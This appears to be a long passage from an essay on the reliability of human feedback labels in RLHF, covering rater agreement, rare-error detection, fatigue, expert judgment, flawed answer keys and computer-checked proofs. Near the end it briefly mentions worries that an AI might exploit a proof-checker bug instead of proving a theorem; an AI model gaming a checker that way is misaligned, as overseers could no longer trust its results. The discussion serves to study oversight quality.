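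Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) ran a smaller, more tightly controlled experiment in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained simulated two-legged figures to stand, walk or run. Each figure spent its first 10,000 steps moving at random and then exploring without a goal. People then compared pairs of short videos of its movements in ten rounds, one every 20,000 steps.

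In each round, the researchers chose the 200 video pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagreed most. Fifty people judged each pair and could choose either video, a tie or "cannot tell". The majority vote became the label, and the researchers used 100 of the labeled pairs for training. In total, 2,033 people from 46 countries made an average of 138 judgments each.

Agreement between labelers rose from a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. At first the figures in the videos only flailed, so neither video in a pair looked anything like walking. Later, one of the two more often did. The rise in agreement looks like the opposite of what happened with Llama 2, but the two policies started from very different points, since a chat model can already give decent answers when preference training begins.

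As calculated at the start of the previous section, if a policy fails with probability f, the chance that a pair contains one failure and one success is 2f(1 − f). That chance is 9.5% when the policy fails 95% of the time, 50% when it fails half the time, and 9.5% again when it fails 5% of the time. Agreement should therefore rise until the policy fails about half the time, then fall as it improves further. A record that covers only part of training may show either trend.

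The ties fit this pattern to some extent. For standing, the easiest of the three tasks to learn, ties became steadily less common. For walking and running, they became less common at first and more common again around the middle of the experiment. Metcalf and colleagues give two different accounts of what happened after that. In the last round, ties were about as common as clear preferences for both tasks.

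### Did human labels fail late in training?

To test whether artificial labels can stand in for human ones, Metcalf and colleagues trained a second set of figures on labels computed from the formula that defines each task's reward. These labels always favor whichever of two videos has the higher total reward. The researchers also trained a third set directly on the formula, without any labels, as a benchmark. In the table below, a return of 1.0 means that a figure earned as much reward as this benchmark.

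| Task | Human labels, up to step 190,000 | Ideal labels, up to step 190,000 | Human labels, steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Ideal labels, steps 190,000 to 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

These figures are averages over ten training runs. The late figures varied by only 0.03 to 0.05 between runs, so a few bad runs do not explain the large gap for standing.

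The researchers concluded that people can no longer guide a policy well once its behavior is close to the target. This would mean that the late pairs were too hard for people to judge, though the formula could still distinguish them.

The timing makes this less certain. The two sets of figures performed almost equally well until the last round of labeling, at step 190,000. The gap opened during the next 310,000 steps, when people had stopped labeling and neither reward model changed. The late returns therefore depend on how well each reward model, trained on labels from all ten rounds, scored movements it had never seen.

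Poor labels in the last rounds could still be responsible, because their effect would show up only afterwards. If so, the human labels should have matched the ideal ones less closely toward the end. That happened only for walking, where the match fell in the last two rounds. For standing and running it rose slightly. Standing had the largest gap in returns, at 0.35, compared with 0.11 for walking and 0.07 for running, yet it was also the task on which raters came to agree most often. Late confusion among raters therefore can't easily explain the gap for standing.

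People may have judged good standing by different criteria from the formula's. The formula produced the ideal labels and also graded the finished policies, so any such difference counted against the human labels. There is some evidence of a mismatch in another task, where Metcalf and colleagues noticed that a figure people had trained to walk was running, with both feet off the ground at once. They could have tested the mismatch explanation by asking people to compare the finished policies. To test their own explanation, they could have replaced only the last few rounds of human labels with ideal ones, or kept collecting human labels after step 190,000.

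The first round allows a cleaner comparison because people and the formula judged the same pairs. After another 20,000 training steps, the figures trained on human labels earned higher returns than those trained on the formula's labels on all three tasks: 0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking and 1.01 against 0.96 for running. Yet the human labels had matched the ideal ones on only 71%, 75% and 58% of the pairs, respectively.

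Metcalf and colleagues think that ties gave the human labels their advantage. When both videos show a figure flailing on the ground, the formula still ranks one higher because of some trivial difference, and the reward model learns to reward that difference. People often called such pairs a tie. The researchers also tried training on only the 100 pairs with the highest agreement. Compared with a random selection, this gave lower returns for standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87), but slightly higher returns for running (1.08 against 1.01). Selecting for agreement removes many of the near-ties, so the results for standing and walking fit the researchers' explanation.

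### The records compared

| Record | What it measured | What it found | Confounds it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2*, 14 weekly batches | Strength of preferences by batch; reward-model accuracy by strength | Near-ties grew and strong preferences shrank; accuracy was 79.1% on the clearest pairs and 54.5% on near-ties | Harder requests, longer answers, new and more practiced raters |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, six rounds | Describes the procedure, with no measure of how labels changed | Developers discarded pairs with weak preferences | Requests became more complex as the policy improved |
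| Bai and colleagues, three stages, the last with five weeks of online updates | One reward model's accuracy on each stage; a single check of agreement | Accuracy fell from 74% to 67%; agreement with researchers was 63% | Changing raters and requests, less training data from the online rounds, possibly a different mix of tasks |
| Nie and colleagues, four batches over three months | One reward model's accuracy on each batch | No decline | Pairs built from several sources and filtered, changing users, no gold labels |
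| *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 15 months | Votes on pairs of unchanged models | "Both are bad" rose by 1.7 points a month; choices between answers were stable in 2024 | New requests each time, visitors identified only by network address |
| Metcalf and colleagues, ten rounds | Agreement, match with ideal labels, and returns | Kappa rose from about 0.1 to 0.45; returns fell behind after labeling stopped | New pairs in each round; one formula both supplied the ideal labels and graded the policies |

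## Rare errors, long outputs and tired raters

As a policy improves, fewer of its outputs contain errors, so raters spend more of their time reading error-free ones. This changes how reliable their verdicts are, even if they judge as carefully as before.

Suppose a rater checks outputs one at a time and flags 70% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs when the *prevalence* of errors, the share of outputs that contain one, falls from 30% to 2%.

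| | 30% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged | 210 of 300 | 14 of 20 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 35 of 700 | 49 of 980 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 94.5% |
| Share of flags that are right | 86% | 22% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 30% |

Accuracy rises only because most outputs are sound, and the rater is better at accepting sound outputs than at catching faulty ones. But nearly four in five flags are now mistaken, so training that penalizes flagged outputs would mostly penalize sound ones.

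Measures of agreement become misleading too, and a team could report that agreement had improved or collapsed depending on which one it chose. Two such raters working independently would give the same verdict on 81% of outputs at 30% prevalence and on 90% at 2%. But Cohen's kappa would fall from 0.48 to 0.14, because at 2% prevalence both raters flag so few outputs that they would agree on 88% of them by chance. Randolph's kappa, which assumes that guessing raters use every label equally often, would rise from 0.62 to 0.80.

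The false positive rate doesn't have this problem, but measuring it takes more gold labels as faulty outputs become rarer. An estimate based on 100 faulty outputs has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Finding those 100 takes about 330 gold labels when 30% of outputs are faulty and 5,000 when 2% are.

### Why people miss rare targets

The example assumes that the rater judges the same way however rare errors become, but people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in displays somewhat like the X-ray images at airport security. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this *low-prevalence effect* in searches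 for letters, driving hazards and signs of cancer. A missed target corresponds to a wrong output that a rater accepts.

In signal detection theory, the extra misses could come from lower *sensitivity*, meaning people are worse at telling targets from harmless items, or from a stricter *criterion*, meaning they need more evidence before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications between conditions where targets were rare and conditions where they appeared about half the time. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), but their sensitivity barely differed. The true shift in criterion is probably smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and the researchers could analyze fewer than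 half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

A stricter criterion would make the rater in the example look even better. Suppose it lowers the share of faulty outputs they flag from 70% to 50%. If their sensitivity stays the same, they will flag only 1.5% of sound outputs. At 2% prevalence, their accuracy rises from 94.5% to 97.5%, although they accept 50% of faulty outputs instead of 30%.

Some of the misses in these experiments are slips. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) asked 20 people to look for a tool among up to 18 objects, and let ten of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without that key, people missed 10% of the tools at 50% prevalence and 31% at 2%. With it, they missed 4% and 10%, and the rise was not statistically significant. After answering "no tool" hundreds of times, people often gave the same answer again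 before they could stop themselves. They averaged less than three seconds per display. A rater who spends several minutes on an answer has time to avoid these slips, so the effect may be smaller in rating.

Professionals working more slowly still seem to miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancers made up about 1% of what the radiologists saw, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added ones. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers the group had missed in the clinic. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study, so prevalence was not the only difference, but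 it would be odd if they had been less careful with what they took to be real patients.

Other medical research has found no such effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which even novices did not miss more lesions when lesions were rare, possibly because the task was easy.

People may also stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied how often the minds of 60 people wandered while they searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed rare targets. If so, asking raters to flag errors more readily won't solve the problem, because they may not have taken in the faulty passage. Planting known errors among the outputs might help keep raters alert, although *Reducing the low-prevalence effect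 with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as hard to reduce.

### When people widen the category instead

Rare errors can also have the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* that people often widen a category when examples of it become rare. In their first study, participants judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from purple to blue, was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

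The effect also appeared in similar studies, even when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent people.

The last of Levari and colleagues' seven studies comes closest to rating text. In it, 84 students read proposals for scientific experiments, averaging 25 words each, and approved or rejected them. For some students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject ethically ambiguous proposals, while students who saw a constant share did not. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching.

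A rater who reacts like this would start to flag awkward phrasing or a debatable emphasis once real mistakes became rare. Suppose the rater in the example now flags 80% of faulty outputs instead of 70%, but is no better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. They would then also flag 9% of sound outputs. At 2% prevalence, they would catch more errors, but their accuracy would fall to 91% and only 15% of their flags would be right.

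Whether people flag less or more as a target becomes rarer seems to depend on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment with and without telling people after each answer whether it was right. As blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people with feedback called fewer dots blue, while people without it called more blue. They suggest that people without feedback notice themselves saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious.

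Most raters don't receive feedback on every judgment because gold labels are too expensive. This makes widening seem more likely, but widening doesn't always occur without feedback. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested experts and novices who separated cancerous blood cells from normal ones. Caruso and colleagues report that when cancerous cells were rare, feedback made both groups more reluctant to call a cell cancerous, but neither group changed significantly without it.

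People's beliefs about prevalence may matter more than feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave their participants no feedback but told them before each set of displays how common the tools would be, and they still missed more of the rare tools. Radiologists also know that cancer is rare without anyone correcting them case by case. Raters who hear that the new policy almost never makes mistakes may likewise become reluctant to flag anything, while raters who have to guess its error rate may flag too much.

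### How far this applies to AI outputs

These experiments used images, colors, shapes, faces and very short texts. Applying their findings to errors in AI outputs is an inference, and its strength depends on how similar the tasks are.

The closest evidence from AI outputs is that "both are bad" votes on Arena rose for models that had not changed. Concept change would produce this rise, since visitors received no feedback and the average model was improving, but so would rising expectations. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that varies only the share of faulty answers.

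Raters may do worse than people in the experiments. Someone looking for a tool knows roughly what tools look like, but a rater has to notice many kinds of error, each of which may be much rarer than errors overall. A 2% error rate could consist of twenty kinds of mistake that each appear in 0.1% of outputs. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, though the rarest kinds may also have been harder to recognize.

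Another difference favors raters who compare two outputs, because they have to choose one no matter how much evidence they need before calling something an error. A change in that criterion should therefore affect flags, "both are bad" votes and pass/fail judgments more than preference labels. The Arena votes from 2024 fit this pattern.

Comparisons are still vulnerable if raters check less thoroughly. Wolfe's account of visual search includes a second threshold, which determines how long people look before they give up. A rater who has found nothing wrong in the last fifty answers may start to skim. Suppose one answer in a pair contains an error, and raters pick at random when they don't notice it. If they notice it 70% of the time, they will choose the sound answer in 85% of pairs, but if they notice it only half the time, that falls to 75%. In the Bradley-Terry model, the penalty for the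 error then shrinks from 1.7 to 1.1, although the error is just as serious.

### Long outputs

The prevalence of faulty outputs depends on their length as well as on the error rate per claim. Suppose 0.2% of a policy's factual claims are wrong and the mistakes are independent. An answer with 10 claims then has a 2% chance of containing an error, and one with 50 claims has a 9.5% chance. A policy that makes fewer mistakes per claim can therefore produce faulty outputs more often if its answers get much longer, as they did during the labeling for Llama 2.

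The extra errors are also harder to find. A rater with time to check 10 claims can check all of a 10-claim answer, but only a fifth of a 50-claim one. If the long answer contains one error and the rater chooses claims at random, they will miss it 80% of the time. Checking every claim in the long answer would take five times as long. Raters can do better than chance by checking the most doubtful-looking claims first, but this works less well if most of the errors left after training look convincing.

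Paying raters per judgment, or expecting the same number of judgments each day, gives them a reason to check a smaller share of each output as outputs get longer. Removing the quota means fewer labels. At the pace of Hwang and colleagues' experts, a rater could get through only about ten sets of three research answers in an eight-hour day.

### Fatigue within a session

People who watch for rare events tend to detect fewer of them as time passes, a decline that psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s by asking people to watch a moving clock hand and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more after the first half hour.

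The signal in a vigilance experiment appears briefly and then disappears, but an AI output stays on the screen until the rater moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that medical images also stay on the screen until the expert moves on. A tired rater can reread a paragraph or take longer, so fatigue might slow raters down before it causes more mistakes. It might also speed them up, if they want to finish.

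The low-prevalence effect doesn't depend on fatigue, though the two are easy to confuse because both get worse as someone reads one good output after another. Half of Fleck and Mitroff's participants started with the 1,000 displays in which tools were rarest and the other half finished with them, but the order made no systematic difference to the results. Evans and colleagues' radiologists read all 100 laboratory cases in about three hours and missed fewer cancers than they had during ordinary work. In Levari and colleagues' first study, people who saw a constant share of blue dots judged the last 200 dots almost exactly as they had judged the first 200, so long repetitive sessions don't always change people's judgments. This last result may not apply to reading, because each dot takes only half a second to look at.

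### Changes over weeks

A tired rater should recover overnight, but a rater whose standards or habits have changed may not. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, recorded the time of every judgment in a project of about ten weeks. Three students, all native speakers, labeled 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training batch, they worked through seven batches of 500.

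Randolph's kappa fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last, with the largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth batches. The overall kappa was 0.76, which is conventionally considered excellent but doesn't show the decline. According to the researchers, agreement also fell from batch to batch in an earlier project on Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá tweets. Because people wrote these tweets, the decline cannot come from an improving policy. Agreement can therefore fall for reasons unrelated to the gap between two outputs.

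The students also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 identical labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Runs of five or more became more common mainly for two students, in the same batches where agreement was lowest. The researchers interpreted this repetition as labeling on autopilot.

Some of the increase in run length could come from batches with more tweets of one kind, or from a growing preference for one label, rather than from inattention. If the tweets came in random order, a careful rater who used the three main labels in the proportions of the final dataset would have an average run of about 1.6. The average would approach 1.9 if one label made up around 60% of the total.

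Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labeled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that people who label at the same time have a similar context and energy level. They also note that the later batches coincided with university tests and deadlines, so the students spread their work over more days.

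But the time between labels was closely tied to the batch. It averaged less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the last, so anything else that changed over those weeks would produce the same pattern. A kappa of 0.98 is also surprisingly high for a task where the line between negative and neutral is often unclear. The labeling tool hid the students' labels from one another, but they may have sat together and discussed the tweets, in which case agreement fell partly because they stopped doing so.

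The study had three raters from one university and no gold labels, so it can't establish how common such a decline is or whether the later labels were less accurate. It also compares batches, not hours within a session. The researchers published the time of each label, so others could check whether agreement falls over a long session and recovers the next day. An anchor set whose outputs appeared at random points in every session would give a clearer answer. If verdicts on those outputs got worse late in the day and improved by morning, that would suggest fatigue, while a change that persisted from week to week would suggest rater drift.

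### Practice works the other way

Raters also get better with practice, as they learn the instructions and common mistakes and need less time for easy cases. The students' typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. They sped up most between the first and second full batches, while agreement remained high, so at that point they were probably learning rather than getting careless. Across individual tweets, the time a student took was not clearly related to whether the three agreed, so a team that flagged every fast rater as tired would often be wrong.

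Practice does not seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. Evans and colleagues studied radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in how far professionals and novices shifted their criterion.

Greater skill can still make up for some of the extra misses. The rater in the example has a sensitivity of about 2.2. Suppose practice raises it to 2.5, while a stricter criterion limits mistaken flags to 1.5% of sound outputs. The rater would then catch 63% of faulty outputs, which is more than the 50% they would catch without the extra skill, but less than the 70% they caught when they were less skilled and errors were more common.

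People can also learn the wrong habit from practice. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, people sorted shapes instead of colors. After the feedback stopped, those who had first worked with it kept the cautious criterion they had learned. A team that trains its raters on a strong policy's outputs and corrects every mistake they make might therefore teach them to flag too few errors. The experiments did not test whether this happens with written answers.

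### The rater state hypothesis

Tired raters may make more random mistakes, but distress could push their judgments in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that immediately acknowledge feelings, validate the user unconditionally and delay practical advice. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data supporting it.

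The strain of reading distressing material could affect preference labels in two ways. Raters might carry it over from other work, such as labeling violent or abusive material, or it might build up while they compare answers to requests about suicide or abuse. In the first case, a rater's preferences should depend on their earlier work. In the second, their preferences should change during a session as distressing requests accumulate.

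The paper uses invented inputs to illustrate how a modest bias could grow. Suppose strain affects 20% of labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more validating answer on those labels. An even split across all labels then becomes 53% to 47%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry model. Collecting more labels under the same conditions will not remove this gap. If the policy is trained to an ideal optimum, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from its starting point, the odds of producing the validating answer increase by a factor of exp(0.12/λ). With λ at 0.1, they more than triple. Real training may not reach that optimum.

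Such a bias from the raters' state would affect more labels as the policy improves, because the answers in each pair would be closer in quality. A shift of 0.12 in the reward gap changes the probability that a rater chooses a given answer by 3 percentage points when the two answers are equally good, but by only about 1 point when the gap between them is 2.

The evidence for the first step is indirect. Research and reporting have documented distressing material, heavy workloads and poor support in content moderation and safety labeling, but there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI outputs. Four of the paper's five predictions concern the behavior of finished models, such as whether extra warmth appears mainly in answers to people in distress. That pattern would not show that strained raters caused it, because a company might have trained its model that way on purpose. The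 fifth prediction is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing material. Testing it requires companies' records of who labeled what and when, and a way to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of changes in the tasks.

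## Outputs that need expert knowledge to judge

An alert rater with plenty of time can still miss an error because they don't know the subject. Most adults can tell whether a summary matches a news article. Far fewer know whether two drugs are safe together for someone with kidney disease, and perhaps a few hundred people can check a calculation in a narrow branch of physics. As the policy is used for more specialized work, fewer raters can judge its outputs.

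Suppose a tenth of a team's raters know a field well enough to pick the better of two answers 90% of the time, and the rest guess. The team overall picks the better answer 54% of the time. By Lee's formula, detecting the better answer takes about 1,640 labels from the whole team but only 16 from the experts. If the other raters share a habit instead of guessing, such as preferring the longer answer, even 1,640 labels may favor the worse answer.

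Sending these outputs to experts helps only if the team has experts in the relevant subfields, and even a large physics department doesn't cover them all. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited faculty members and graduate researchers, nearly all from Yale, to check the problems in six physics tests for AI models. The team checked only 56 of the 70 problems in one test, CritPt, partly because it had no experts in some of the subfields.

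### How far non-experts get

GPQA, a test from 2023, shows how well skilled people do outside their own field. It has 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), non-experts got 34% right, although they could search the web and spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question. People who had or were working toward a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting problems that the experts identified in retrospect.

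A rough calculation can convert these people's accuracy at answering questions into an estimate of their accuracy at judging outputs. If everyone either knows an answer or guesses, the non-experts knew 12% of the answers and the experts 53%. Given one correct and one wrong answer to compare, the non-experts would pick the correct one 56% of the time and the experts 77%. In the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to a reward gap of 0.24 for the non-experts and 1.2 for the experts. A reward model trained on the non-experts' labels would therefore give correct and wrong answers nearly the same reward. Real outputs also include explanations, which could help non-experts or mislead them.

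When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on its hardest part, GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have stopped being informative (*GPQA Diamond*). The experts' 65% isn't directly comparable because it covers the full set, while Diamond includes only questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

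### When checking is easier than producing

A rater can sometimes check an output without having the skill to produce it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes about two dozen attempted divisions, but anyone given the answer 89 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, however hard the proof was to find. Programmers can run tests on code, although the tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include.

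Medical advice is hard to check because its effects may take months to appear, and a patient who recovers might have recovered anyway. Business strategy is hard to check for a similar reason, since a company that follows one strategy never learns how the alternatives would have turned out. Omissions are also hard to notice in both fields. To see that an answer should have asked about a drug allergy, a rater has to know that the allergy matters, which is much of what they would need to know to write the answer themselves.

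Some of the knowledge needed to judge an output is local. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine ophthalmologists to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, from scratch or by editing a language model's drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, and much of the editing adapted them to local practices and patients' expectations. An equally qualified doctor from another country might have approved the drafts unchanged.

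### Can doctors still improve the answers?

HealthBench tests models on 5,000 medical conversations. Arora and colleagues at OpenAI developed it with 262 doctors from 60 countries and released it in May 2025. GPT-4.1, a language model, grades the responses using about 48,000 criteria, and its verdicts matched doctors' about as well as doctors' verdicts matched each other.

OpenAI also had doctors write responses, with and without seeing a model's answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve the responses of September 2024 models by editing them, while doctors who worked without AI scored lowest. By April 2025 the doctors' edits no longer helped, and unedited responses from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors' responses. On the whole benchmark, o3 scored 0.60, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o from August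 2024.

This is a concern for teams that train policies on experts' corrections, because the corrected answer may no longer be better than the original. It is much weaker evidence about how well doctors rate answers, since a doctor who fails to write a better answer may still spot a fault. For example, a doctor might immediately notice a dangerous dose in a long answer, yet write a replacement that loses points for leaving out other details.

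The test also favored the models in some ways. OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers, and GPT-4.1 graded a comparison in which it also took part. To find out whether doctors can still judge these responses, researchers could plant medical errors in some of them and count how many the doctors miss.

### How often experts agree

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured expert agreement on a much wider range of work. Its tasks came from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, and experts in each occupation compared unlabeled work from AI models and a human professional. On the 220 tasks used for grading, reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes on average, about a quarter of the estimated 404 minutes a professional needed to do the task.

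Two experts agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. If every comparison had a right answer, their average accuracy was at most about 85%. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. Hwang and colleagues found the same pattern with research reports.

The researchers also asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost to the human professional. In 23% of the ratings, these experts preferred GPT-5's work. Their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and in about 3% of the ratings they judged the work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. With a plain preference label, a slightly weaker report and a dangerous diagnosis both count only as losses.

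Experts disagreed about as often on questions of business strategy. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts graded six models' answers to 413 questions about executive decisions in Europe. Two experts independently graded each set of six answers, which took each of them about five hours. Kendall's tau between their rankings (the share of pairs of answers ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders) averaged 0.34. Ignoring ties, this means two experts ranked about 67% of pairs in the same order.

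The experts also checked every answer against a list of 5 to 10 requirements from the question's author. Rankings based on these checklists had a tau of 0.43, which means about 72% of pairs were in the same order. The checklists therefore made the experts somewhat more consistent, but limited them to judging what the question's author had thought of.

Even with this much disagreement, about 100 questions were typically enough to rank the six models, because individual differences average out. A team can therefore learn which policy is better overall from experts whose verdicts on single answers are unreliable.

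Unlike the doctors in HealthBench, EuroExec's experts could still write better answers than the models. For 33 of the questions, the experts who wrote them also wrote ideal answers, which other experts graded without knowing who had written them. Of these answers, 92.4% solved the task, while the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of all 413 tasks. These figures probably overstate the gap, because the question writers also wrote the grading checklists and had revised their questions until a smaller model met no more than 60% of the requirements. Still, the graders ranked the human answer above all six models' answers 74% of the time.

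Expert labels are expensive, too. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an oncologist can cost up to $500 an hour. At that rate, if each comparison takes an hour, confirming that oncologists prefer a new policy 60% of the time would take 263 labels and cost about $130,000. At a 55% preference, it would cost about $525,000. A team using online human feedback would face such costs in every round, and it might not get the same experts back. Arnal and colleagues, for example, expect that adding newer models to their benchmark would eventually mean repeating the whole study with other people.

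### When the answer key is wrong

Experts usually supply the gold labels, and a strong policy may be right more often than they are. Suppose a policy answers 96% of questions correctly, 90% of the gold labels are correct, and the policy's errors are independent of the label errors. When exactly one of the two is right, it will be the policy 73% of the time. Disagreements between a strong policy and the labels are therefore a good place to look for label errors.

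Ansari and colleagues asked physicists to find out what had gone wrong on 250 questions from four of their six physics tests. The original graders had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on these questions. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts.

| Test | Questions checked | Faulty question or reference answer | Grader rejected a correct answer | Model was wrong |
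|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The model was wrong on only 12 of the 250 questions. Many of the grading mistakes came from programs that couldn't match equivalent formulas written in different forms. On HLE-Physics, where the main problem was the questions, the model's average score rose from 47% to 79% after the researchers removed the 86 faulty ones. The two scores cover different sets of questions, so not all of the increase comes from correcting mistakes.

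On these four tests, the physicists checked only answers that the graders had rejected, so they couldn't find cases where the model and the key made the same mistake. Any such cases would make the corrected scores too high.

Other subjects have similar problems. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by the research organization FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong.

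Disagreement with the answer key alone doesn't prove that the key is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one of the tested models had answered correctly. It found two wrong answers in the key to a high school exam with 25 such questions, and none in the keys to two other exams. The remaining questions were hard, depended on images, or referred to other questions that the models couldn't see, and someone had to go back to the exam to tell these cases apart.

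### When a computer checks the proof

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the rater's work. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and the proof's source code, but no paper. The code was in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Reading all 17 million lines at one line per second would take more than six months without a break.

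Formal checking used to require a lot of human labor. Writing a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified his proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent programs confirmed that it proved the Riemann hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Several proof checkers, some written by outside contributors and in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

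This approach relies on the checkers, which can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen an AI do this without being asked. Breitner had just created a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept false proofs, assuming standard set theory is sound. The communities used it along with the other checkers.

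None of these programs can check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so people still have to read it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* reports that the statements in the release take up about twenty lines, including a more general version of the hypothesis. The statements depend on definitions in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had already carefully examined Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

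Such statements are easy to get slightly wrong. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) recounts that an early Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis left out a condition. The hypothesis says where the zeta function can equal zero. The function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. If that value had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The assigned value is about −0.977, so the original version happened to be correct. Two mathematicians noticed the problem, and Loeffler and Stoll's statement now excludes 1.

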